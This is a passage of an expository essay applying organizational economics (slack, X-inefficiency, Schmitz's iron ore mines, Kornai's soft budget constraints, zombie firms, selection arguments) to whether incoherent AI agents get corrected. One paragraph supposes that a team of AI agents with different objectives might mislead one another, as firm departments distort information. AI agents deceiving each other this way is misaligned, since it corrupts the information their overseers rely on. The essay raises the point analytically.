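Slack can hide problems even when it is useful. Suzuki (2014), in *TMTs' Characteristics, Organizational Slack, and Organizational Performance*, describes the worry that managers will use slack to cover losses and tolerate poor performance. *The silence of the slacked* (2025) argues that slack can also keep a firm from noticing important signals from outside. This is a serious drawback for an incoherent agent, which has to notice a loss before it can address the cause. The washing machine firm, for example, did not learn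 what its full warehouse was costing until prices fell.

Managers can also spend slack on new products instead of on easing conflict. Pitelis proposes that they will ease conflict when relations inside the firm are hostile and competition from other firms is weak, and innovate when colleagues get along and competition is intense. *Content and process*, published much later, still finds the theory unclear about when each happens. If Pitelis is right, slack preserves inconsistency most in firms that face weak competition and so are unlikely to suffer for being inconsistent.

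### How far an AI agent resembles a firm

Some of this carries over to a single AI agent with several objectives. An agent that maintains a company's software might be instructed to run every test before releasing a change, and to release urgent fixes within ten minutes. Suppose the tests take 1,000 minutes on one machine. With 100 machines, the agent can finish them in ten minutes and follow both instructions. With ten machines, they take 100 minutes, so it has to break one instruction when a fix is urgent. The instructions don't specify which matters more, and the agent's owner might not discover this until the company cuts the computing budget.

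An agent that handles each task separately can also make the same mistake as the two washing machine plants. It might pay $50 to speed up one delivery by a day, and accept a week's delay on another to save $5. Accepting the one-day delay and paying the $5 would have lowered both the total cost and the total delay. An owner with plenty of money might never compare the two deliveries.

This protection depends on the objectives having limits. Cyert and March's firms have slack because their members settle for acceptable results. Similarly, once the tests finish within ten minutes, the agent has no use for another hundred machines. But if it were told to find as many bugs as possible and to release as quickly as possible, it could always use more machines. It would then have no slack, and would have to trade one aim against the other however many machines it had.

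The most important difference between a firm and an AI agent is that a firm's members can leave. The firm therefore has to keep each of them satisfied, and settling a conflict can do more harm than the conflict itself. An agent's makers can decide that speed matters more than testing, and nobody inside the agent will object or leave. An inconsistency in an AI agent may therefore be easier to repair than one in a firm. It may also go unnoticed for longer, because nobody inside the agent will complain if it neglects testing, whereas a firm's production manager would complain about extra changeovers well before they appeared in the accounts.

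This difference weakens Bales's comparison with company boards. Boards may tolerate the risk of circles because directors and shareholders are more willing to accept decisions they had a vote on. A single AI agent gets no such benefit, so it would have less reason to stay exploitable. The comparison holds up better if boards tolerate the risk because circles cost them very little, but an agent that makes thousands of trades a day still gives outsiders far more chances to exploit it than a board that meets once a month.

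Cyert and March also expected departments with conflicting goals to distort the information they pass on in order to influence decisions. The sales manager may exaggerate how many customers would leave if the firm sold fewer products, and the production manager may exaggerate the cost of switching production between products. A single agent with two objectives may avoid this problem, because it has no one obvious to mislead. A team of agents with different objectives might mislead one another, which would make the team more like a firm.

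Unlike an AI agent's objectives, the people around it can leave. A company's sales staff may want its agent to accept every customer's request, while its lawyers want the agent to refuse the risky ones. The company could avoid the argument by putting both demands into the instructions, much as the washing machine firm avoided one by filling its warehouse. Managers might leave the contradiction in the software even if it were easy to remove, because removing it would mean telling either the lawyers or the sales staff that they had lost.

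## Whether competition makes firms stop wasting resources

A firm with comfortable profits can afford a full warehouse and two plants that undo each other's work. Its owners would have more reason to object if a rival were taking its customers. In 1935 the economist John Hicks suggested that a monopolist's greatest benefit may be a quiet life, an idea now known as the quiet-life hypothesis. If he was right, competition should make firms waste less, and it might also make them notice and remove inconsistencies that cost them money.

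### How much firms waste

Economists used to measure the harm from monopoly mainly by the sales it prevents. Suppose monopolies produce half of a country's output and charge 20% too much, and customers respond by buying 30% less. The loss is about ½ × 20% × 30%, or 3% of what the monopolies produce, which is 1.5% of national output. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, considered even these numbers far too high. One estimate put the loss in the United States in 1929 at 0.07%.

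This calculation assumes that monopolies make their products as cheaply as possible. Leibenstein doubted this, and coined the term X-inefficiency for their avoidable costs. If a third of a country's industries were monopolies, and a lack of competitive pressure raised their costs by only 0.3%, the country would lose 0.1% of its output, which is more than the 1929 estimate for lost sales.

Leibenstein's evidence suggested that the real gap was much larger. In several Asian countries, advisers from the International Labour Organization rearranged factory equipment, changed working methods or introduced payment by results. Costs often fell by more than 25% without new machinery. At a refrigerator factory in Israel, output per worker rose by 75%, which cut labour costs per refrigerator by 43%. In Egypt, one oil refinery produced nearly twice as much per worker for years as another less than half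 a mile away. The less productive refinery began to improve rapidly under new managers, with the same workers.

Leibenstein admitted that these cases might not be typical, and that some factories had gained new knowledge as well as motivation. But ignorance can't explain why some factories in India and Pakistan had gone back to their old methods by the time the advisers returned a year or more later.

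### Whether the waste buys something

The article provoked what Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, calls a firestorm of criticism, and George Stigler was among the leading critics. Stigler argued in 1976 that what Leibenstein called waste is output of another kind, such as leisure. Suppose a shop pays its staff for eight hours a day, and they spend one of those hours chatting. The shop gets only seven hours of work, but the staff enjoy the other hour and might want higher wages to give it up. In Stigler's view, the shop produces both sales and pleasant conversation, and an economist who counts only the sales will wrongly think it inefficient. He attributed other differences between firms to ignorance and mistakes.

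Leibenstein had come close to this view in 1966, when he wrote that many people trade some output for less pressure and better relations with colleagues when competition is light. But in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, Leibenstein (1978) refused to abandon the concept and complained that Stigler's case ultimately rested on nonscientific appeals.

Harvey Leibenstein proposed "selective rationality" as an alternative to Stigler's maximizing firms. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *X-inefficiency is an underrated idea* (2021), he says that people would like to give little attention to the constraints they face but feel they ought to give more, so they compromise. Outside pressure leads them to give the constraints more attention.

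A manager like this might use the same supplier for years without checking prices. If someone showed her a supplier that was 10% cheaper, she would switch, so she wasn't knowingly paying extra for something she enjoyed. Stigler could answer that she enjoyed not having to check. But if every loss can be explained by some comfort the manager got in return, no evidence could show that a firm wastes anything.

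If Stigler is right, these firms are coherent. The people in them willingly give up money for comfort, and competition makes them choose less comfort by raising its price. We could then learn little from them about whether competition would repair circular preferences. If Leibenstein is right, people lose money and get nothing they value in return, like the victim of a money pump, and competition makes them look for the loss. The manager with the expensive supplier may only be wrong about prices, but the pressure that makes her check her bills might also make the academic with three contracts count the dean's bribes.

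Both views predict that costs will fall when competition increases. To choose between them, we have to look at what else is lost when costs fall and whether anyone valued it.

### The iron ore mines

*What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) studies an industry in which competition arrived suddenly. For nearly a century, mines near the Great Lakes had supplied the region's steel mills without foreign competition, because iron ore is expensive to ship relative to its price. In 1994, for example, shipping a ton from Brazil cost $6.50 to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago. The European price was $38.03, so Brazilian mines would have earned more by selling in Chicago only if the price there was above $55.88 (38.03 + 24.35 − 6.50).

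Between 1979 and 1982, steel production fell sharply in Europe and the United States. European ore prices then fell too, and Brazilian mines began offering ore in Chicago for much less than local mines charged. The local mines faced permanent closure. In Minnesota's mines, output per hour had shown little trend in the 1970s, but it rose by 121.5% between 1980 and 1987. Canadian mines also doubled their output per hour, and at their best they got nearly 60% more ore from the same materials.

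Average productivity could have risen without any mine improving, if the worst mines had closed. Economists therefore distinguish the incentive effect of competition, in which surviving organizations improve, from the selection effect, in which the average rises because worse organizations shrink or close. In Minnesota, closures never accounted for more than 7% of the gain since 1980, while improvement within mines always accounted for at least 73%. Schmitz also found that new technology, changes in scale and better-skilled workers contributed little.

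Most of the gain came from changes in work rules. Before the crisis, machine operators weren't allowed to replace a fuse or tighten a bolt on their own machines and had to wait for repair staff. Repair jobs fell into nearly 30 classes, so a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could have done. At shift changes, a van took each truck driver back to base and returned with a replacement, which could leave the truck idle for half an hour. At Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, repair staff worked more than half of all hours before the crisis and about 28% afterwards.

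The old rules gave workers some rest, which fits Stigler's account, but they also left machines idle. The mines' furnaces ran at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and turning them off for a short repair saved nothing, so they burned fuel while the mine produced no ore. Schmitz argues that workers who wanted free time had no reason to want idle machines. Even if the rules existed to protect repair jobs, the mine could have paid the same people to rest, let operators fix their own machines, and had money left over to share.

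Schmitz suggests reasons why nobody changed the rules earlier. Managers and different groups of workers may have disagreed about how to divide the gains, or doubted that the others would keep their promises. The local towns, which already taxed every ton, might have raised their taxes. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) models the case, starting from an industry in which businesses and unions shared the surplus.

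If Schmitz's suggestions are right, everyone involved could have had coherent preferences while the mine as a whole burned fuel for no one's benefit. The washing machine firm was in the same position when one plant undid the other's savings. In that case, competition would have ended a dominated strategy without changing what anyone wanted. This supports the claim that pressure removes pointless losses, but it is weaker evidence that pressure would fix one agent's circular preferences.

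Managers can also end such a deadlock without a crisis. In 1986, new owners took over Robe River, an Australian iron ore mine, and abruptly abolished its restrictive work practices. The union and the regional government resisted, but the owners mostly prevailed within a few months, and output per hour tripled over the following years. No other Australian mine did the same for many years, so firms can leave an available improvement unused for a long time if nothing forces them to adopt it.

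Competition among several local mines in Minnesota did not force them to stop wasting resources. Inland Steel opened a new mine there in the late 1970s, but it had little room to undercut the existing mines because it operated under essentially the same union contract and taxes.

Schmitz also mentions the major US railroads, which kept most of their restrictive work rules after deregulation in the 1980s. He takes this as a sign that competition hadn't increased very much. That may be true, but if he judges how much competition increased by whether the rules changed, the railroads can't count as evidence for his theory.

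### Managers protected from takeover

Managers can face competition for control of the firm as well as for its customers. If a firm does badly, its shares become cheap, and an outsider may buy control and replace the managers. Many US states have passed laws that make hostile takeovers harder. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used these laws to study what managers do when a takeover is less likely.

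Each law applied to firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their plants were. The researchers could therefore compare plants in the same area whose owners were incorporated in different states. This helped them separate the law's effects from those of local events such as a recession.

When the laws protected managers, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. The firms closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. These managers seem to have preferred to avoid difficult decisions. If they had wanted to run the biggest possible company, they would have opened more plants.

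Stigler could easily explain this. Workers received the higher wages, and the managers may have got friendlier colleagues and fewer arguments in return. So the study supports Hicks's idea of the quiet life, but it doesn't show that anyone failed to get what they wanted.

In the working paper *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2009, published 2010), Giroud and Mueller asked whether competition for customers restrains managers when laws weaken the threat of takeover. After such laws passed, firms in less competitive industries performed significantly worse, and their wages, overheads and input costs rose. Firms in competitive industries showed no significant drop in operating performance and no such rise in costs. Investors seem to have expected this, since share prices fell in the less competitive industries and barely moved in the others when newspapers first reported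 the laws.

This suggests that strong rivals can keep managers from relaxing even when their jobs are safe from a takeover. It doesn't show that firms in competitive industries waste nothing. If a firm's costs were 10% too high both before and after the law, the study would find no effect.

In 2018, Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry challenged the practice of treating these laws as experiments, which more than 40 later papers had copied. They argued that a law's effect depends on what protection a firm already has. For example, a firm might have a "poison pill", which lets its other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a hostile bidder acquires a large stake. Other state laws and court decisions also affected how well managers were protected from takeovers, and some firms had lobbied for the laws that protected them. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for such differences in nine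 earlier studies, the conclusions changed substantially. This weakens the evidence that takeover laws provide for the quiet-life hypothesis, including the finding that it holds only where competition is weak. The evidence from the mines doesn't depend on these laws.

### More competition between concrete plants

The mines were a single industry in an extreme crisis. In *Why Is Productivity Correlated With Competition?*, Backus (2020) studied ordinary differences in competition among some 300 local markets for ready-mix concrete in the United States. Concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants compete mainly with others nearby. Census records for 1982, 1987 and 1992 gave output in cubic yards, so Backus could measure how much concrete each plant made from its inputs without using prices, which tend to be higher where competition is weak.

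He measured competition by the number of plants per square mile. But a very productive plant may discourage rivals from opening nearby, which would make competition look less beneficial than it is. He therefore used only the differences in density that he could predict from local demand for concrete, measured by building permits and road spending.

When competition was one standard deviation higher, plants made 3.98% more concrete from the same inputs. On his logarithmic scale, that corresponds to about 2.3 times as many plants per square mile. He then estimated where the gain came from:

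| Source of the gain | Extra output from the same inputs |
|---|---|
| Plants became more productive | 3.39% |
| Less productive plants closed | 0.34% |
| More productive plants got a larger share of sales | 0.25% |
| Total | 3.98% |

To isolate the effect of closures, Backus compared plants that had the same underlying productivity five years earlier. In his model, owners decide whether to close a plant using what they know at that time, so closures can't explain why one of these plants later does better than another. The method assumes that owners can't foresee or influence later changes in a plant's underlying productivity.

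His other test needs fewer assumptions. If competition worked only by closing weak plants, it would raise productivity at the bottom of the range and leave the top almost unchanged. But the best plants gained about as much as the worst. The selection effect was small even though about a third of plants disappeared between one census and the next, because closures did little more to raise productivity in competitive markets than elsewhere.

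Backus had limited evidence about what plants in more competitive markets did differently. They specialized more in concrete and used more management hours relative to production hours. He suggests that better managers may be reducing waste, such as concrete that hardens inside a truck's drum and is expensive to remove. Waste of this kind doesn't seem to make anyone's work more comfortable. But he didn't observe it directly, and he found no further evidence in data from a survey of management practices.

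The gain from competition is small compared with the differences between plants. A plant one standard deviation above average made about 31% more concrete from the same inputs than an average plant. Some of this is probably measurement error, but the gap suggests that many plants have costs far more than 4% above those of the best. An agent that lost 1% or 2% of its resources through incoherence would be hard to pick out among them.

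### How pressure reaches decisions

With a quarter of Minnesota's iron ore mines mothballed and the rest closing temporarily, fear of closure led many miners to give up the old practices voluntarily. New contracts then introduced profit sharing and looser work rules. The US steel industry also suffered badly, but nobody doubted that it would survive in some form. From 1980 to 1988, output per hour rose by 63% in steel and 103% in iron ore, even though steelmakers had much better new technology. Schmitz attributes this to the fact that only iron ore mining was threatened as a whole industry.

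Stronger competition can also reduce managers' effort, as Klaus Schmidt showed in a 1997 model. When a firm makes less profit, its manager has more reason to fear closure, but its owner may gain less from lower costs and so be less willing to pay for them. Suppose a manager could save $1 on every unit the firm makes, but would want a $400,000 bonus to do the work. If the firm sells a million units, the owner saves $1 million and will pay the bonus. Now suppose rivals take most of the firm's customers, and the savings would reduce its chance of closure from 50% to 10%. If losing the job would cost the manager $500,000, the lower risk is worth $200,000 to the manager, who will now do the work for a $200,000 bonus. But the owner will still refuse if the savings are now worth less than that to the owner.

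If the firm still sells 250,000 units, it saves $250,000, and the owner pays the bonus. If it sells only 150,000, the bonus costs more than the work saves, so nobody cuts the costs, leaving aside what the owner would lose if the firm closed. Likewise, the owner recovers the cost of finding and repairing an inconsistency in the firm's decisions only if the firm makes enough decisions afterwards.

Competition can also help owners notice waste. In a model by Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz, which Backus cites, an owner can learn about how hard a manager is working by comparing the firm with its rivals. Suppose the manager of a town's only concrete plant reports that costs have risen by 10% because cement is more expensive. The owner may have no way to check. But if there are five other plants in town and their costs have risen by 4%, the manager has to explain the other 6 percentage points.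 The comparison works whatever caused the extra cost, so the owner would have the same reason to investigate if the plant's purchasing software were paying to switch suppliers in a circle.

But comparing a firm with its rivals reveals only waste that the rivals don't share. In Leibenstein's 1966 article, each firm adjusts its costs to what it expects the industry's average to be, and the industry can settle well above the lowest possible cost. Suppose every firm could make a product for $60, but each lets its cost drift to $40 plus half of last year's industry average. If the average starts at $100, it falls to $90, then $85, and eventually settles at $80. If it starts at $60, it rises to $70, then $75, and also settles at $80. Leibenstein assumes many firms, each too small to affect the others' prices or costs, so plenty of competitors aren't enough to prevent this.

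If all the firms in an industry used the same AI purchasing agent, and every copy had the same circular preferences, their costs would rise together. An owner who compared costs would see $80 at every firm and think it was normal.

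## Organizations whose losses are covered by someone else

Miners in Minnesota gave up their old work rules because they feared that their mines would close for good. Managers of state firms in socialist Hungary had much less to fear, because the state usually paid a firm's bills when the firm couldn't. Kornai reports in *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System* that only about 26 firms a year stopped operating there between 1976 and 1982, and many of those closed for reasons other than money.

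The Hungarian economist János Kornai said that an organization has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to cover its losses. He first wrote about the idea in 1976 and developed it in studies of Hungarian firms, including *"Hard" and "Soft" Budget Constraint* (1980, reprinted in 2008). Such an organization can keep wasting money or making inconsistent decisions even if it isn't rich itself.

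### How the expectation of rescue changes behaviour

A firm with a hard budget constraint has to cover its costs from its own revenue, and it closes if it keeps failing to. Kornai compares the relationship between the state and its firms to an insurance contract. Under socialism, the state insured every loss in full. It could pay a firm a subsidy, reduce or postpone its taxes, reschedule its debts or arrange a new loan on easy terms. Where the state set prices, it could also let the firm charge more. Suppose a firm spends $11 million making goods it sells for $10 million. A $1 million subsidy, a $1 million loan that nobody expects it to repay, or a 10% price rise that drives away no customers would close the gap.

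Managers have little reason to avoid waste if someone else covers their firm's losses, just as fully insured people have little reason to avoid damage. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) describes a firm's budget constraint as softer the more likely the firm thinks it is that someone else will cover its excess spending. Suppose a manager could save her firm $100,000 by finding cheaper suppliers, but would only bother if the firm gained at least $30,000. If the firm bears its own losses, she makes the effort. If she is 80% sure that the state would cover the extra cost, the firm's expected gain is only $20,000, so she keeps the current suppliers, and the firm wastes $100,000 even if the state never pays.

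The same calculation applies to losses from incoherence. If an agent loses an amount *L* through circular preferences, and someone else covers the loss with probability *p*, the agent's expected loss is only (1 − *p*) × *L*, so it has less reason to change those preferences. A soft budget constraint also makes firms less sensitive to prices, which would make them easier to exploit. If someone had run a money pump against a Hungarian state firm, the Hungarian state would in effect have covered the losses.

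In a later article, also called *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014), Kornai argues that the problem develops only when firms come to count on rescue, so a single bailout needn't cause it. He says it also appears in many kinds of organization under capitalism, and he objects to treating it as peculiar to socialist firms.

Kornai explained the rescues mainly by paternalism, with officials refusing to let the firms under them fail. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that there are stronger reasons. One possible reason is that a rescue can be the cheapest option once money has gone into a bad project, even if officials feel no loyalty to the firms.

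### Why funders keep paying for bad projects

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, model a bank that can't tell good projects from poor ones when it lends. A good project finishes on time with one payment, while a poor one needs a second and still doesn't earn back the total.

Suppose a poor project needs $1 million now and $1 million later, and returns $1.5 million when it is complete. A bank that knew this at the start would refuse to fund it, because it would lose $500,000. But suppose the bank finds out only after it has spent the first million. If it stops, it loses that million. If it pays the second million, it gets $1.5 million back and loses only $500,000 overall, so it pays.

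The entrepreneur can foresee this. Suppose she would be $100,000 worse off if she started the project and it was stopped, because of the work involved, but $200,000 better off, in salary and reputation, if she completed it.

| | Bank stops after the first payment | Bank makes the second payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | −$1,000,000 | −$500,000 |
| Entrepreneur | −$100,000 | +$200,000 |

Someone with a poor project wouldn't apply for a loan if she believed the bank would stop after the first payment. The bank would therefore like to announce that it never makes second payments, but she knows that it would change its mind. Suppose ten people apply, eight with good projects that each earn the bank $300,000 and two with poor projects that lose it $1 million in total. The bank still makes $1.4 million, so it keeps lending, but it would make $1 million more if people believed its threat, because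 those with poor projects wouldn't apply.

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money among several lenders. Suppose a completed poor project sells for either $5 million or nothing. If the bank supervises closely, which costs it $1 million, the chance of a sale is 50%, so the project is worth $2.5 million less $1 million, or the $1.5 million in the example. If the bank doesn't supervise, the chance is 18% and the project is worth $900,000. A bank that provides all the money supervises closely because the project is then worth $600,000 more.

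Now suppose the first bank has only $1 million and needs a second bank to make the later payment. The second bank can't see how closely the first one supervises. If it trusts the first bank to supervise closely, it will ask for $2 million of the $5 million from a sale, since a 50% chance of $2 million is worth the $1 million it lends. That leaves the first bank with $3 million. Close supervision is then worth 50% of $3 million, minus $1 million, or $500,000, while doing nothing is worth 18% of $3 million, or $540,000, so the first bank will do nothing. Both the second bank and the entrepreneur realize this, so the bank won't lend $1 million to a project worth $900,000, and the entrepreneur never applies.

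In this model, the lender gets into trouble because it is able to pay. Dewatripont and Maskin note that by a "large" bank they mean one with a lot of money available to lend, whatever its total size, and that a socialist state is an extreme case because it can print money. Abundant resources therefore do protect bad decisions here, but the funder has to be the one who has them.

The problem is worse when the funder also cares about the entrepreneur's welfare. If completing a project would return only $900,000, a bank that cared only about profit would refuse to provide the second million. A state that also counted the entrepreneur's $200,000 would pay, because the total benefit of $1.1 million would exceed the $1 million cost.

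Dividing the money among small lenders has a drawback, because they may also refuse to fund excellent projects that take a long time. Capable entrepreneurs will then choose quick projects with modest profits. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this could help explain why British and American firms seemed to plan less far ahead than German and Japanese firms, which relied more on large banks.

### Firms that banks keep alive

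Japan later became the best-known example of banks that kept lending to firms that couldn't repay. Many firms reached that point as Japanese share prices fell by about 60% in the three years after their 1989 peak and commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) call these firms zombies in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*.

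The banks' main motive was to avoid admitting losses. International rules required them to hold a minimum amount of capital, and a bank that called in a bad loan would usually have to write off some of its capital. A bank that had lent $100 million to a failing firm would usually have had to set aside $70 million if it classified the loan as at risk, but at most $15 million if it eased the terms instead. The banks also hoped that the firms would recover or that the government would step in, and they feared public criticism for refusing credit during a recession.

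To find the zombies, Caballero and colleagues estimated the least interest that the safest borrowers would pay and looked for firms that paid less. They ignored profits and productivity because defining zombies as unproductive firms would have made industries with many zombies look unproductive by definition. By the early 2000s, about 30% of the listed firms in their study were receiving subsidized credit, and these firms held about 15% of the assets.

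Zombies harmed healthy firms by keeping prices low and retaining workers whom other firms could have hired. As the share of zombies in an industry rose, healthy firms invested less and added fewer jobs. Caballero and colleagues estimate that, depending on the industry, investment was 4% to 36% a year lower than it would have been if the share of zombies had stayed at its historical average. A slump in an industry could create zombies and discourage healthy firms from investing, so the comparison between industries may exaggerate the harm. But the productivity gap between healthy firms and zombies also widened, as we would expect if only unusually productive firms could make money in a crowded market. Caballero and colleagues cite two studies that found that, in many Japanese industries, the firms that closed had been more productive than those that survived.

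Hofmann, Liu and Shim's *Zombie firms in emerging Asia* (2026) covers ten economies, including China, India and Korea. A firm counts as a zombie once its operating profit has been less than its interest payments for three years in a row. Zombies rose from about 11% of firms in 2008 to 17% in 2021, and their share of all corporate debt rose from 9% to 20%. They were older than other firms and lost money on average, but paid slightly lower interest rates. Their banks had more bad loans than the banks of healthy firms.

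From 2011 onwards, 93% to 95% of zombie firms were still zombies a year later. If 94% remained each year, more than half would still be zombies after ten years. Some of this persistence comes from the definition, because a firm stops counting as a zombie only after its earnings cover its interest for three years in a row. But a firm whose profits don't cover its interest for years must be getting money from somewhere else. Hofmann and colleagues found that zombies got a larger share of their borrowing from banks than similar healthy firms did, so banks are the most likely source.

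In China, the state owns the largest banks and many of the firms that borrow from them, so it can support a firm as its owner, its lender or both. Kornai's 1986 article discusses Chinese state firms alongside Hungarian and Yugoslav ones. Hofmann and colleagues cite two other studies that describe zombie firms as a significant problem in China. Hofmann and colleagues' own figures combine state-owned and private firms, so they don't show how much of the increase came from state ownership.

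These firms were not rich, and neither were many of the banks that supported them. In Japan, the government guaranteed bank deposits, so much of the risk ended up with taxpayers. An agent's loss share therefore depends on whose resources are counted. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets loses $1.2 million a year by reversing its own decisions. On its own, it has a loss share of 120% and would fail within a year. If a bank with $1 billion covers the losses, they take only 0.12% of the bank's resources each year, and the firm can continue for as long as the bank is willing to pay.

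None of these studies measured whether firms' decisions were consistent. But a lender who covers every loss also covers losses from inconsistency. If a bank had covered the profit the washing machine firm lost when prices fell, the firm's sales and production managers could both have kept what they wanted.

### When rescue is worth the money

Some firms that can't pay their debts are still worth keeping. Suppose a factory earns $5 million a year before interest and owes $8 million a year in interest. It is insolvent, but it still produces more than it uses up. Its lenders might do better to accept $4 million a year than to close it, because the problem is its debt rather than how it is run. If the factory lost $5 million a year before paying any interest, cheaper loans wouldn't make it worth running.

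Saving jobs can justify covering even this second kind of loss for a while. Suppose a factory loses $2 million a year and employs 500 people. If it closed and they were all out of work for a year, the state would pay $3 million in unemployment benefits, at $6,000 each, so covering the factory's loss would be cheaper. If they could find new jobs in three months, the benefits would come to $750,000 and closure would be cheaper. Socialist firms also provided housing, meals, medical care and kindergartens, so workers lost much more than a wage when one closed. But if Caballero and colleagues are right, supporting failing firms also slows the creation of new jobs, so the support may itself prolong the need for it.

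Failures can also spread. Suppose firm A owes $1 million to firm B, which owes $1 million to firm C, which owes $1 million to its workers. If A doesn't pay, B and C may fail too, even if both are well run. A loan of $1 million to A would settle all three debts.

Hungary had long chains of this kind. As the state withdrew its support, many firms seem to have covered their losses by not paying their suppliers, who replaced the state as the source of cover without being asked. By November 1991, 1,017 firms were owed a total of 160 billion forints in overdue payments, about a third more than all firms owed to the banks.

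### How the cover ends

The Hungarian government cut subsidies from 12% of national output to less than 3% and introduced a modern bankruptcy law. The courts announced 159 liquidations between September 1986 and the end of 1988, and 2,227 in 1992. Overdue payments between firms fell from a peak of 197 billion forints in April 1992 to 104 billion by December, a fall Kornai attributes partly to the bankruptcies. When Hungary's trade with the other socialist countries collapsed, its firms adjusted rapidly, doubling the share of exports that went to the European Community. But unemployment rose above 12%, and Kornai accepts that the bankruptcies contributed to the fall in production.

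Even then, the government made exceptions for some firms. Kornai compares a government trying to rule out rescues to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, except that politicians prefer not to be bound. He recommends setting the conditions for a rescue by law, limiting it to a fixed period and making every case public. These rules address the problem in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, where a lender's promise to stop lending is worthless if the lender can easily break it. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) also compares this problem with others in economics that arise because people can't commit themselves in advance.

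Bankruptcy law can give lenders more reason to stop lending to failing firms. If recovering money from a failed firm takes years and yields little, a bank may prefer to keep lending. Nilsson Hakkala and Kumar (2026), in *Zombies, Insolvency Reform, and Misallocation of Capital*, found that after countries reformed their insolvency laws, zombies borrowed less and paid more for credit, while firms that had been short of credit could borrow more. They estimate that the reforms raised productivity by 3.5% over five years.

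The lender's finances matter too. *Breaking the Shackles*, an OECD working paper on Europe, attributes about a third of the harm that zombie firms do to capital allocation to weak banks. It also found that healthier banks were more likely to be associated with fewer zombie firms in countries where insolvency law didn't obstruct restructuring. This makes sense, because a bank needs enough capital to survive admitting a loss and a legal way to recover what is left.

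### Who covers an AI agent's losses

An AI agent that buys things usually spends someone else's money, so someone else covers its losses from the start. When the assistant bot wastes $1 a week on gym memberships, its owner pays. Developers may also cover losses, as they did when AI agents ran unprofitable small shops. Investors may in turn cover the developer's losses, and the state may step in after them if enough people depend on the company.

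Kornai's managers became careless because they expected help. Covering an AI agent's losses can preserve its inconsistencies even if the agent expects nothing, because other people usually decide whether to repair it. The agent's expectations matter less than whether those people bear the losses. Suppose the bot has a million users, who together lose $52 million a year, and its developer could fix the flaw for $1 million. If 1% of users notice and cancel a $20 annual subscription, the developer loses $200,000 a year and may well decide that the repair isn't worth it. If the developer had to refund every wasted dollar, the repair would pay for itself in about a week.

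In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, dividing the losses leads to closer scrutiny, because the second bank has to decide whether to hand over $1 million. Dividing the bot's losses among its many owners has the opposite effect, because each owner pays an extra dollar a week automatically and may never check what it is for. The owners could go on covering the losses for years, and would probably stop only when someone added up the total or a competitor offered a bot that didn't waste money.

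An owner who does notice might set a spending limit. But suppose an agent has spent its $1,000 budget on organizing an event and needs another $1,000 to finish. If the event is worth $1,500 to the owner and the first $1,000 is gone either way, the owner will probably raise the limit. A limit works better if someone who gains nothing from the event, such as the company's finance department, decides whether to raise it.

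Investors also have to decide whether to keep funding an agent that loses money. A rich technology company can continue, because each further payment may look worthwhile once the earlier ones are sunk. A start-up that has to find new investors every year is more constrained, since the new investors have no earlier losses to recover and can't easily check how well the old ones supervised the work.

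The state has the strongest reason to step in when an agent's losses threaten something many people rely on, such as a hospital's supply of medicines. But the state could pay the hospital's debts and still require the hospital to replace the agent. Unlike closing a factory, which puts its workers out of a job, replacing a purchasing agent may require little more than buying and installing new software.

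## Whether selection removes inefficient organizations

Wasteful firms should run out of money sooner than careful ones, and then have to close if nobody rescues them. An industry could therefore become more efficient even if none of its managers learned anything. In the iron ore mines and the concrete plants, closures raised productivity much less than improvements inside the survivors did, but those studies covered only about a decade, and selection may take longer. An argument from selection would suit the forecast about AI well, because it doesn't require an incoherent agent to notice its losses or want to reform.

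### Behaving as if they maximized

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the cars on that road are still moving, and their drivers chose it by luck rather than wisdom. If someone moved the petrol to another road, different drivers would get through, even though nobody had changed course. Alchian thought that economists could predict which firms would survive in much the same way, without assuming that managers knew what they were doing.

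Friedman (1953) used the idea that selection removes inefficient firms to defend economic theory. Critics had complained that business people don't and can't maximize returns as the theory assumes. He considered this irrelevant unless a different assumption gave better predictions. In a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), he allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit, chance or anything else. He argued that firms prosper and expand if they happen to act as a well-informed maximizer would, and otherwise lose resources and need outside help to survive. Economists could therefore treat firms as if they maximized returns. The forecast that only coherent AI agents will remain has the same structure, with expected utility in place of returns.

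Alchian had made the weaker claim that a firm needs positive profits to survive and can make them by being better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, add that selection can only pick from behaviour already present, so it cannot pick profit maximization if no firm maximizes profit.

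### Winter's conditions

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a doctoral thesis at Yale, finished in 1964. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that in his models of an evolving industry, the conclusion depended on several assumptions that Friedman hadn't mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, observes that economists often quote Friedman's defence but are less familiar with Winter's critique. The main conditions are roughly these:

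1. Firms follow different rules for making decisions, and some of the rules are good.
2. Each firm keeps its rules from one year to the next.
3. Profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink.
4. Conditions stay the same for long enough that the differences add up.

The second condition comes from Edith Penrose's 1952 criticism of Alchian. If a firm chose its methods by rolling dice every year, its success this year would not help predict its success next year, and the survival of successful firms would not preserve the methods that made them successful. Penrose also doubted the fourth condition, because firms facing uncertainty try to change their environment instead of waiting to see whether they fit it.

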